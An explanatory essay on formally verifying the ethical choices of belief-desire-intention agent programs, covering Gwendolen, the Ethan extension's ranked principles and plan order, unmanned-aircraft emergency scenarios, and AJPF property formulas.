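# Model checking the ethical choices of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent programs

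## What a BDI agent is and what it means to model check one

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent program decides what to do using explicit records of its beliefs (what it treats as true), desires (what it is trying to bring about) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Researchers have written such programs to make high-level decisions for unmanned aircraft, satellites, cars and rescue robots, mostly in simulation or on test rigs. Model checking uses a tool to examine every possible execution of a program within a finite set-up, looking for one that breaks a stated rule.

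Computer scientists, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have combined BDI agents with model checking, and in the 2010s they began applying the combination to ethical choices. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides by Fisher and Dennis, describes a typical case. An unmanned aircraft has failed and will certainly crash, but it still has enough control to choose between hitting a school, a field full of animals or a road. A programmer can give the agent an order of priorities that puts people before animals and animals before property. The model checker then searches for any execution in which the agent picks one option when a less bad one was available.

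### Beliefs, goals and plans

The BDI model comes from the philosophy of human action. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces it to Bratman's book *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which set out to model how people reason about what to do, and dates the software that followed from 1987, when Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System appeared. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, together with the steps it has planned for them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) adds that adopted intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another. An aircraft can have the goals of finishing a survey and getting home early, and must choose between them only when they conflict.

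In a running program, these words name data structures. Most of the work on checking ethical choices uses Gwendolen, a BDI language that Louise Dennis and colleagues designed with model checking in mind. A belief in Gwendolen is a logical fact in a store, and "the agent believes the runway is clear" means that this fact is in the store or follows from its contents by the program's rules. An intention is a stack of steps, each stored with the event that led to it. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a room. When the robot commits to cleaning, it puts two steps on the stack, one to go to the room and one to vacuum it. When it starts the first step, a plan replaces that step with three smaller ones (work out a route, follow it, enter), and the vacuuming step stays beneath them until the robot has finished them.

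Plans are what the programmer mainly writes. Each has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and sometimes on its goals, that must hold before the agent may use the plan. The body lists the steps: actions, which the agent hands over to other software, and changes to its own beliefs and goals. Here is an invented agent with three plans, in something close to Gwendolen's notation, for a small aircraft that has to come down:

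```
+!landed : { B runway_clear }                ← touch_down, +landed;
+!landed : { ~B runway_clear, B fuel_low }   ← set_down_in_field, +landed;
+!landed : { ~B runway_clear, ~B fuel_low }  ← circle;
```

The symbol +!landed marks when the agent adopts the goal of having landed. B means "the agent believes", ~B means "the agent does not believe", and +landed adds "landed" to the agent's beliefs.

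The agent runs this program in a loop called the reasoning cycle. Dennis divides the cycle into six stages: choose an intention to work on, collect the plans whose trigger and guard fit, apply one of them, carry out the top step of the stack, take in new percepts, and read messages from other agents. A percept is information from outside the agent that becomes a belief. If the toy agent starts with plenty of fuel and no information about the runway, only the third guard holds, so the agent circles. It still doesn't believe that it has landed, so it keeps the goal and plans for it again. When the percept runway_clear arrives, the first guard holds, the aircraft touches down, and the agent records the belief "landed", which meets the goal. If the programmer had forgotten the third plan, the agent would have kept the goal but done nothing about it until a belief changed and a guard became true.

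In this notation, ~B runway_clear means only that the agent lacks the belief that the runway is clear, so the agent makes the same choice whether the runway is blocked or the runway sensor is dead. The order of plans can also matter, because a Gwendolen agent keeps its plans in an ordered list and, by default, uses the first one that fits. The three guards above exclude one another, so their order makes no difference. But if the programmer treated low fuel as the urgent case, moved the field plan to the top and shortened its guard to { B fuel_low }, the aircraft would land in a field when fuel was low, even if the runway was clear. A programmer can replace the default with another rule for choosing among the plans that fit, as Ethan, the extension of Gwendolen for ethical choices, does.

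### Who decides and who flies

The toy agent's single step touch_down stands for a long stretch of continuous control, with many small corrections to speed, pitch and heading. The agent program contains none of this control. Engineers call this split a hybrid architecture, in which a discrete agent makes the choices and conventional controllers carry them out. Fisher (2015), in a talk also called *Verifiable Autonomy*, explains it using an ordinary cockpit. The autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft steady and route it around obstacles, while the human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In the hybrid design, the agent takes over the pilot's decisions and the autopilot does the same work as before.

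The control side and the agent need different kinds of information. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite system in which the control side handles readings such as a thruster fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent handles facts such as "a thruster is broken". A separate layer translates between them, so the agent rarely sees an exact sensor value. Instead, it gets an alert when a reading crosses a threshold. This makes checking much easier, because a program that reacts to a handful of yes-or-no facts has far fewer situations to check than one that reacts to real numbers.

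The hybrid automaton is an older way to combine choices with continuous control. It is a set of states, each with equations for how quantities such as speed and pressure change while the system is in that state, and conditions for moving to another. Dennis and colleagues object that this design mixes the decision rules with the physics, which makes the rules hard for programmers to read or reuse. They also object that both the programs and the tools for checking them scale badly as the decisions get more complicated, and that it is hard to extract a high-level explanation of why the system acted as it did.

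An agent program largely provides that account already, since the guards on its plans are the reasons for its choices. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) therefore put a BDI agent in charge of robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, and confine neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising what a camera sees. They call the agent's logic "(relatively) easy to inspect", and the qualification is fair. The basic aircraft agent in Fisher and Dennis's slides, which taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands, already has 36 plans. A person can read them all, but it is much harder to work out by eye how they interact for every order in which percepts might arrive.

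### Checking every execution

A model checker works mechanically with states, transitions and executions. A state is a snapshot of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, together with its environment. A transition is a step from one state to the next. An execution is a complete run of the system, a sequence of states that may be infinite.

The toy agent is small enough to do on paper, given some simplifications. Look only at the moments when the agent is about to pick a plan, and lump everything after landing into one state. Assume that every action succeeds and that the low-fuel warning, once on, stays on. The runway percept may come and go as it likes. That leaves five states:

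| What the agent believes | What it does | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| No clear runway, no fuel warning | Circles | Any of the first four rows |
| Clear runway, no fuel warning | Touches down | Landed |
| Clear runway, fuel low | Touches down | Landed |
| No clear runway, fuel low | Sets down in the field | Landed |
| Landed | Nothing | Landed |

The aircraft can circle any number of times before it lands, so the agent has infinitely many executions. A tool can still cover them all, because the agent has only five states and every execution is a route through them.

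Researchers state what should be true of those routes in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The box, □, means "always" (now and at every later moment), and the diamond, ◇, means "eventually" (now or at some later moment). Formulas can also use B from the agent language, with the same meaning as in the guards. A program satisfies a formula when the formula is true on every execution.

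The formula ◇B landed means that the agent will eventually believe it has landed. It fails because on one execution the runway never clears, the fuel warning never comes on, and the aircraft circles forever. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample. The run could never happen in reality because aircraft burn fuel, but nothing in the set-up rules it out. The person doing the check can fix this by building that fact into the simulated surroundings or by writing it into the formula as an assumption. The formula then becomes ◇B fuel_low ⇒ ◇B landed, which means that if the agent eventually believes fuel is low, it eventually believes it has landed. This version passes, as does the stronger □(B fuel_low ⇒ ◇B landed), which requires that whenever the agent believes fuel is low, it eventually believes it has landed.

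The badly ordered version of the program, which ranks a field above a clear runway, also satisfies both formulas, because neither refers to where the aircraft comes down. A model checker covers every execution, but it checks them only against the formula it is given, and a formula about ethics has to refer to the options the agent rejected.

In a larger program the counterexamples are less obvious. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a satellite agent that had to return to its path after venting fuel had pushed it off. They tried to prove that it would always do so under suitable conditions, but the proof failed. One of the bugs responsible could make the agent try to go to two places at once if a message asking it to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery. Ordinary testing might eventually have found this bug if a tester had thought to send the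 message at that point.

All these formulas are about what the agent believes. A conventional safety check tries to show □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replace this with a more modest goal, □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They do so partly because no one can write an exact model of the world, and so no one can prove what an action will do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare the agent with a person. Someone who took account of all the available information and competently made the safest choice has behaved safely, even if things then went wrong. They argue that the most important thing to show about an autonomous system is that it never knowingly chooses a dangerous option.

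Their rescue robot searches a grid of squares for earthquake survivors. The checker confirmed □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)), meaning that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This property holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, because it concerns only the robot's beliefs. Likewise, the properties above about the toy aircraft would still hold if a false "clear" percept led it to land on something parked there. "Verified" therefore does not mean "will not hit anything", and the sensors have to be checked separately, by testing or by other mathematics.

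### Checking a model or checking the program

The table of five states is a model, in the sense that gives model checking its name. Somebody read the program, decided which details mattered and wrote a simpler description that should behave the same way. Conventional model checkers such as Spin work on descriptions of this kind, but the description may not match the program. A modeller who didn't know that Gwendolen takes the first plan that fits could draw the same table for the badly ordered program, and then prove things about an aircraft that always prefers the runway, although that program doesn't always prefer it.

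Program model checking removes that step. The tool runs the program itself and, wherever more than one thing could happen next, tries every possibility. Fisher and Dennis say such checks take minutes or hours, while conventional tools take seconds. Luckcuck and colleagues note the advantage that the code being checked is the code the agent will run in operation. This is nearly true, but Gwendolen programs run on a Java virtual machine, and the checker substitutes its own modified version, so it would miss a fault in the ordinary machine. More importantly, the sensors and the aircraft must still be modelled in software written for the check, and that Java code would still contain the assumptions made above about the fuel warning and about actions always succeeding.

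Java PathFinder is an open-source model checker for Java programs. Because most agent languages run on Java, Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators extended it into Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The Agent Infrastructure Layer, which sits between AJPF and the agent languages, is a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages. Every language built with it stores beliefs and goals in the same data structures, so AJPF can find them when it evaluates a property such as "the agent believes". Gwendolen is one of these languages and, like most agent languages now in use, descends from AgentSpeak. Together, these tools are called MCAPL, for Model Checking Agent Programming Languages.

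### Ethics in the plans and ethics in the agent

Some agents already choose between bad outcomes without any notion of ethics in the program. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) presents a Gwendolen agent that drives a simulated taxi on a grid of streets. When obstacles make a crash unavoidable, the agent should steer for the one that will do the least damage to the taxi. The paper uses AJPF to check that the agent always chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and a moderate-damage one if there is not. This preference is built into the agent's plans, and the agent has no separate statement of it to consult.

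The usual terms for ethical agents come from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) gives cash machines and autopilots as examples. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) describes such an agent as acting from ethics and not merely according to it.

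By that definition, the taxi and the toy aircraft are both implicit. The aircraft's preference for a runway over a field exists only in the way its guards are written. To make the aircraft explicit, a programmer would have to move that preference out of the guards and into a ranking of things to avoid, then label each plan with what it would violate. The agent could then work out for itself which plan is least bad, and the model checker could check each choice against the ranking.

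## Giving the agent ranked principles and a rule for choosing plans

Ethan adds ranked principles and a rule for choosing plans to Gwendolen. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) introduced it as a prototype for unmanned aircraft in situations their programmers had not planned for. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) took the work further and claims that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Like the properties in the previous section, this claim concerns only what the agent believes. It also covers only the plans the agent has. The MCAPL Project still distributes the language as Ethical Gwendolen.

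### From general principles to a ranked policy

In this work, an ethical principle is a statement of something the agent should not cause or allow. (The 2013 paper mostly uses the term "ethical concern".) Dennis and colleagues start with four that apply almost anywhere, ranked from the worst to violate to the least bad: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. They call these principles "formal", a term from moral philosophy for principles that leave out the particular situation. An aircraft can't check a route against "do not harm people" until someone has worked out what would count as harming people at that moment. Moving ten metres to the left might run somebody over if the aircraft is on the ground, but is probably harmless if it is in the air.

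The programmer therefore writes concrete versions of the principles for each context. In the prototype a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing, and each entry has the form

E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context, φ is the concrete principle and i is its rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher rank is worse. E(lineup, do not collide with people, 3) means that while the aircraft is lining up on the runway, hitting a person is a violation of rank 3. All the entries for one context make up the ethical policy for that context. The designers write the policy in advance, so the agent chooses its actions but not its principles.

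Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the idea more abstractly in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A policy is a finite set of principles with a total order, so any two principles can be compared, though they may be equally serious. An agent with a principle φ considers it unethical to "allow or cause" the opposite of φ. The word "allow" matters for aircraft because carrying on without a decision also has consequences, which the agent has to judge too.

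Dennis and colleagues describe the concrete policy as a refinement of the formal one, but the prototype stores only the concrete entries and never checks them against the formal list. The two disagree in one place. The formal list treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the policy for lining up on a runway reverses this order, giving damage to the aircraft rank 1 and damage to airport hardware rank 2. The reversal does not change any choice in the scenarios below, but a programmer could make a more serious mistake in the same way, and the agent would follow it.

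### What Ethan adds to the reasoning cycle

Unlike an ordinary Gwendolen agent, an Ethan agent stores the identifier of each plan it uses, the values it filled in for the plan's variables, and the goal it was pursuing. From then on, it leaves that plan out when choosing how to reach that goal, even if the plan's guard still holds.

This rule would change the behaviour of the toy aircraft from the previous section, which circles while the runway is not clear and fuel is not low. An Ethan version would circle once. If the runway was still not clear, it would have no untried plan left, so it would ask an outside planner for help. It sends the planner its current goal and the principles that apply in the current context. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the principles it would risk violating. The agent adds these plans to its library and picks the least bad. If that plan fails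 too, the agent excludes it based on the record and moves on to the next least bad.

Dennis and colleagues wrote stand-ins that return a fixed set of plans for each scenario instead of building a general planner, since they were interested in what the agent does with the plans it gets.

The plans in the agent's ordinary library have no annotations. The paper assumes they are ethical by default because earlier work had verified them against the Rules of the Air, which pilots are legally required to follow.

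### The plan order

The agent needs a rule for comparing plans that each violate several principles. Dennis and colleagues say they favour plans that violate the fewest principles "both in number and in gravity". This doesn't settle which plan to choose when one violates fewer principles but another violates less serious ones. Their formal definition puts gravity first.

Write n_r(p) for the number of principles of rank r that plan p violates. To compare plans p and q, start at the worst rank and work down until the two counts differ. The plan with the smaller count at that rank is the more ethical one:

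p is more ethical than q ⇔ n_r(p) < n_r(q), where r is the highest rank at which n_r(p) ≠ n_r(q)

If the counts agree at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

The 2013 paper states this rule as two conditions, the first of which has a misprint. S1 and S2 are the sets of principles that plans p1 and p2 violate. As printed, p1 is more ethical if some principle in S2 has a higher rank than every principle in S2, which is impossible because no principle can outrank itself. The second S2 should evidently be S1, so that p1 is more ethical if p2 violates something worse than anything p1 violates. The misprint does little harm because the other condition covers the same case. That condition requires S1 to have fewer violations than S2 at some rank, and every worse violation in S1 to be matched by one in S2. If p2's worst violation is worse than any of p1's, then p1 has no violations at that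 rank and no worse ones to match. The matching has to be one to one, because the printed wording, "exactly one concern in S2" for each, would otherwise allow two violations of rank 4 to be matched by a single one.

Dennis's later slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, support this reading. In them, a plan is worse if the worst principle that only it violates is more serious than the worst principle that only the other plan violates. However, their tie-break does not quite match the definition. If those worst principles are equally bad, the plan that violates more principles in total is worse. Suppose plan A violates one principle of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while plan B violates two other principles of rank 4. Under the definition, A is better because it has one violation at rank 4 against B's two. Under the slides' rule, B is better because it has two violations in total against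 A's three. The difference only appears when several principles share a rank. It is probably loose wording in a talk, but *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) repeats it. Anyone rebuilding Ethan should use the definition's counts at each rank.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses the same order in a proposal for building explicit ethical rules into the development of AI models. Its program, a few dozen lines of C, counts violations from the highest priority down. When plans tie, the program reports that the policy does not settle the case, so that a person can be asked or a new principle added. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". The 2013 paper just calls tied plans equally ethical, and an Ethan agent presumably takes whichever comes first in its list.

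### Three aircraft in trouble

Dennis and colleagues drew their three test scenarios from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a licensed private pilot.

In the first scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. The policy ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft at 1, hitting airport hardware at 2, hitting people at 3 and hitting a manned aircraft at 4. The program listing printed with the scenario reverses these ranks, a mistake that checking the policy itself should catch. The planner returns three routes. Turning left risks the unmanned aircraft and the lights, turning right risks the unmanned aircraft and the person, and going straight on risks the manned aircraft.

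In the second scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, so the agent turns right and waits, but its sensors still show the intruder coming at it. It has no other plan for avoiding a collision, so it calls the planner. The policy gives rank 2 to breaking the turn-right rule or the rule about staying above 500 feet, rank 3 to hitting objects on the ground, and rank 4 to hitting an aircraft. The agent first turns left, but the intruder matches that turn as well. The agent must then choose between an emergency landing and a return to base. Both risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing also breaks the 500-foot rule and might hit something on the ground, so the agent returns to base, which works.

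In the third, fuel is low and the agent cannot find a safe landing site. The ranks here are 5 for hitting people, 4 for damaging critical infrastructure, 3 for hitting objects on the ground, 2 for breaking the 500-foot rule and 1 for damaging the aircraft. The agent can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road.

| Scenario | Plan | Ranks violated | Counts, worst rank first | Agent's choice |
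|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Chosen |
| | Turn right | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | |
| | Straight on | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Chosen, but fails |
| | Emergency landing | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | |
| | Return to base | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | Chosen next |
| Low fuel | Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| | Field with people | 5, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | |
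| | Empty public road | 4, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Chosen |

The agent compares two plans by reading their rows of counts from left to right, and the first column where they differ decides between them. In the low-fuel case, rank 5 rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at rank 4, and rank 3 rules out the power lines.

Simpler rules would not always work here. An agent that counted violations would go straight on in the brake failure, because hitting the manned aircraft is one violation and each turn has two. An agent that looked only at the worst rank could not choose between the power lines and the road, or between the emergency landing and the return to base, because each pair ties. Adding up the ranks gives the same choices as the plan order in all three scenarios, but the choices would differ if the low-fuel case had no road. The ranks for the power lines add up to 10 and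 those for the people to 7, so an agent that adds ranks would land among the people, while Ethan would choose the power lines.

The low-fuel case also shows why the annotations need to be concrete. In Dennis and Fisher's 2024 retelling, which uses the formal principles, the power lines and the road both violate only "do not damage property", so the two plans tie on those labels alone. They also add an empty field, which beats every other option because it violates nothing.

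### Ranking or veto

Ethan lets the agent violate any principle if every other plan is worse. Many people would expect a machine's ethical rules to be stricter. Dennis and colleagues discuss Turilli's argument that a rule for a machine should prevent the forbidden action, because people can break a rule and accept the punishment, while a machine is indifferent to punishment.

Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech took this approach in an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, a separate component that vetoes or ranks the actions another part of the system proposes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how the governor intercepts any action that involves lethal force and gathers evidence about the situation. It then vetoes any action that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet on its list.

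A veto makes sense when refusing to act is acceptable. For example, a weapon that doesn't fire can't kill the wrong person. Refusing to act is not acceptable for the aircraft with no brakes, and all three of its routes violate a principle. If every principle were a veto, the governor would block all three routes and the aircraft would keep rolling towards the manned one, which the policy ranks as the worst of the three outcomes.

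With ranked principles, the manufacturer can never promise that the aircraft will not steer at people. It can promise at most that the aircraft will do so only if every other plan it had was at least as bad. How strong that promise is depends on which plans the planner produced. AJPF can check a property of this kind, and Dennis and colleagues did so for the intruder scenario.

Drechsler and Plump give most of their principles a numerical priority, but the programmer can mark a principle as hard. The program then rejects any action that violates it as long as some alternative violates no hard principle. In their example, they set a ban on discrimination against a minor inconvenience, and few would object to the result. But the same illustrative policy gives protection of human life the highest priority without marking it as hard, so by their definition the program would choose an action that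 endangers a life over one that discriminates. A designer who wants a rule with no exceptions has to accept cases like this or mark several rules as hard and decide what happens when they conflict. Their C code resolves such conflicts by comparing the hard rules' priorities.

Ranked principles can also look like contrary-to-duty obligations, which logicians have studied since the 1960s. These are duties that arise only once another has been broken. For example, someone who damages a parked car, which they ought not to do, then ought to leave a note. Dennis and colleagues stress that Ethan's principles instead all apply at the same time. In the low-fuel case, the rule about objects on the ground applies from the start, and it decides between the power lines and the road because both plans violate the same principle at rank 4. If lower-ranked principles only applied after a worse violation,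 a left turn away from the intruder would not count as a violation, because it breaks a rule of rank 2 and nothing above it. An Ethan policy cannot directly express "if you have hit something, report it", though a programmer could perhaps get the effect by treating the aftermath of a collision as a separate context.

### Always, or only when normal plans fail

Ethan uses its principles only when no ordinary plans are left. Dennis's slides distinguish ethical systems of this kind, in which one part constrains the rest, from "global" ones, which treat every decision as an ethical decision.

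There are two good reasons to use ethics as a fallback. First, the programmer writes the ordinary plans in advance, so engineers can check them before the agent runs, and a plan that has passed a check against the Rules of the Air doesn't need to be weighed again each time the agent uses it. Second, Dennis and Fisher note in their 2018 paper that most everyday decisions involve at most one ethical consideration, so there is rarely anything to rank. Exceptional cases are harder because the system may need planning or machine learning to find a way out. Dennis and Fisher call these techniques "inherently challenging to verification", which is why Ethan applies its ethical check to what the planner returns.

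The weakness is that the agent must first detect that things are no longer normal. In the brake-failure program, the ordinary plans depend on a belief called all_well, which is true whenever the agent does not believe that the brakes have completely failed. If the steering jammed instead, all_well would stay true, so the ordinary plans would still apply and the agent would continue its take-off without consulting its ethical policy. The problem is milder in the intruder scenario, where the agent has to turn right, wait, and see the turn fail before it considers anything else, a delay that could matter with an aircraft coming head-on.

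Ethan also requests new plans only when it has none left, not when all the ones it has are bad. In the brake failure, it picks the least bad of three routes without looking for a fourth. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that most systems they surveyed were similarly reactive, vetoing or ranking what another component suggests. An exception was the "consequence engine" built at the Bristol Robotics Lab, which simulates the outcomes of a robot's possible actions and can divert it from its task to protect someone.

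### Keeping the policy away from the planner

When the agent asks the planner for help, it sends the principles but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy and letting the planner return the single most ethical plan. They rejected this for privacy reasons, because the planner may belong to someone else and an operator may not want to reveal how its aircraft ranks one harm against another.

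The other benefit, which they don't spell out, may matter more for their project. Because the agent does the ranking, the ethical choice happens inside the code that the model checker runs. If the planner made the final choice, a proof about the agent program would show only that the agent obeys the planner. The planner still has to label its plans correctly, and a wrong label leads to a wrong choice, but trusting its labels is a narrower assumption than trusting its ethical judgement.

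Under this arrangement, the planner has the list of principles but not their ranks, so it can label the routes it finds but can't search for the least bad one. It might return three bad routes and miss a better one that a search guided by the ranks would have found.

### What the order ignores

Dennis and colleagues say they consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not to what degree. Landing in a field with one person and landing in a field with fifty would both get the annotation {5, 2}. Dennis and Fisher call this an open problem in the 2018 paper, writing that nobody yet understands well what makes a suitable principle, or how far annotations should include the severity of a harm and the uncertainty about it.

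GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson that the same paper surveys, does take amounts into account. It scores each option on features such as privacy and patient safety, and uses a rule learned from the judgements of professional ethicists to decide when a large difference on one feature outweighs a small difference on another. This is closer to how people weigh harms, but someone has to score every feature and defend those scores, whereas Ethan requires only a judgement of which of two harms is worse.

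Under Ethan's order, lesser violations also never add up to a greater one. If each rank has only one principle, the order works like a sum of penalty points, with 1 point for violating rank 1, 2 for rank 2, 4 for rank 3 and 8 for rank 4. Violating the first three together gives 7 points, one fewer than violating the fourth. If ranks held more principles, the points would have to grow faster from rank to rank, but the result would be the same. This works well enough for weighing killing someone against damaging property. It is harder to accept for neighbouring ranks, such as infrastructure and ground objects, where a sensible person might prefer one slightly worse harm to many slightly lesser ones.

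Adding up numerical scores for harms also causes problems. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) give the example of scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as a death. They think this does not match intuition. A ranking avoids such numbers by treating a higher-ranked harm as worse than any number of lower-ranked ones.

The most serious omission is probability. Kolker and colleagues say the Ethan approach assumes determinism, meaning each action has one known outcome. In practice, Ethan's annotations list what a plan *risks* violating, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone gets the same label as a near certainty.

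In their main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, and he could take it from her house without permission. In the simplest version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. His chance of surviving the wait is therefore 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

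Kolker and colleagues don't run this case through Ethan, but it is easy to work out by hand. Waiting risks Hal's death. Taking the insulin risks both Hal's and Carla's deaths and is also stealing. Because stealing has every fault that waiting has and more, the plan order puts waiting first, however the principles are ranked. If Hal waits, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he stole the insulin, he and Carla would each have a 25% chance of dying.

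A designer could fix this by listing a harm only when its probability passes some threshold. But the threshold would then determine the ethical decision, and it would be in the planner, outside the ranked policy that people are supposed to be able to inspect.

Adding probabilities while keeping strict ranks does not solve the problem either. Kolker and colleagues built a planner that uses probabilities and tested it on a longer version of the story. When Hal's life and Carla's had equal rank, the planner chose to steal the insulin. When Hal's life ranked strictly higher, any chance of saving him justified endangering Carla. When Carla's ranked higher, Hal had to stay at home because no risk to her was permissible. With a strict ranking, the lower-ranked life matters only when the options are exactly equal for the higher-ranked one. Their own method handles equal rank by checking, for each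 possible outcome, whether someone looking back could fairly say that another choice had been foreseeably better.

### When two policies apply at once

So far the agent has been in exactly one context at a time, and the designers have known every context in advance. Dennis and colleagues admit that both are simplifying assumptions. Real contexts can overlap, as when an aircraft meets an erratic intruder while short of fuel, which could easily happen.

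In their abstract example, the policy ranks φ1 at 1 and φ2 at 2 in one context, and φ1 at 1 and φ3 at 2 in an overlapping context. Both φ2 and φ3 are worse than φ1, but their order relative to each other is undefined even though both have rank 2, because a rank only gives a principle's place in its own list. The combined policy is therefore no longer a total order, and a plan that violates φ2 cannot be compared with one that violates φ3.

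The aircraft scenarios contain an example of this. The intruder and low-fuel policies share two principles and rank them the same, with the 500-foot rule at rank 2 and objects on the ground at rank 3. The intruder policy then gives rank 4 to hitting an aircraft, while the low-fuel policy gives rank 4 to damaging critical infrastructure, such as a power line, and rank 5 to hitting people. Merging the two lists would make hitting another aircraft as bad as bringing down a power line and less bad than hitting a person on the ground, though nobody chose that ordering. It would also conflict with the brake-failure policy, which ranks hitting a manned aircraft above hitting people.

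Dennis and colleagues say the plan order would need to be extended to handle pairs of principles that nobody has compared and policies that contradict each other, but they leave this to future work. For contexts that the designers did not foresee, they suggest giving each context its own agent. An aircraft entering an unfamiliar place would send this agent its formal principles, such as "do not harm people", and get back a list of what would count as violating them there. The aircraft would keep its ranking private, as it does with the planner. The proposal works only if both agents understand the formal principles the same way, which an aircraft arriving somewhere for the first time would struggle to check.

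## Stating what is to be proved

An Ethan agent is supposed to choose a plan that no untried alternative beats under the plan order. Checking this with AJPF requires writing it as a formula, which can be weaker than the original requirement. Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish properties that test whether an agent applies its ranking correctly from properties that test whether the designers chose the right ranking. The formulas that Dennis and colleagues checked in 2013 are of the first kind, but an agent can satisfy them and still make one kind of wrong choice.

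### AJPF's property language

AJPF's property language combines operators about the agent with operators about time. Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, defines six operators that apply to a single moment:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f is among the agent's beliefs, or follows from them by its rules |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
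| ID f | the action f is waiting in one of the agent's intentions |
| A f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |
| P f | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

The "environment" in the last two rows is the verification environment, the software that stands in for the sensors, the planner and the physical world during a check. The operator A describes what the agent has attempted. For the toy aircraft, A touch_down becomes true when the agent issues that command and stays true until another action changes the environment.

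Besides □ (always) and ◇ (eventually), the language has U (until) and R (release). The formula p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p holds at every moment before that. The formula p R q means that q holds up to and including the moment when p becomes true, or forever if p never does. The manual's definition of R swaps p and q, but its worked example uses the standard reading given here.

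Each operator takes a single fact, such as landed or human(5,5). An underscore can stand for any value, but the operators in a formula can't share a variable, so nobody can directly write "for every plan the agent has left".

It is easy to write a formula that doesn't match the English. One of the manual's exercises asks for a formula meaning that an agent called the lifter eventually believes there is a human in a certain square, but the formula printed with it is about a different agent, the medic. In another, the English is that if the lifter intends to visit two squares, the medic will eventually have the goal of assisting a human. The printed formula is

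I_lifter goto55then34 ⇒ G_medic assist_human(5,5)

The formula has no ◇ and no □, so it applies only to the first moment of each run. If the lifter has not yet selected a plan at that moment, the left side is false and the formula holds whatever the medic does later. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating properties into ordinary language so that people untrained in logic can compare them with the requirements. Doing that here would reveal both mistakes.

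### Beliefs and facts

The toy aircraft adds the belief "landed" as soon as it has issued touch_down. Unless the control software reports a failure, a formula such as □(B fuel_low ⇒ ◇B landed) holds even if the aircraft bounces and climbs away again. The rescue robot in the 2018 paper by Dennis and colleagues updates its beliefs even earlier. Its plan adds the belief that the robot is in the next square before issuing the command to move there, so a property about the robot's believed location would describe where it has decided to go.

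A programmer can improve on this by letting the belief come from a percept, so that the agent believes it has landed only when a sensor reports contact with the ground. Whether the formula holds then depends on the sensor. A formula that uses the P operator is also about the programmer's simulation, not the real world. For example, another of the manual's exercises is □(A_lifter move_to(5,5) ⇒ P human(5,5)), meaning that whenever the lifter's last action was to move to that square, there is a human there to perceive. AJPF looks up the human in the verification environment.

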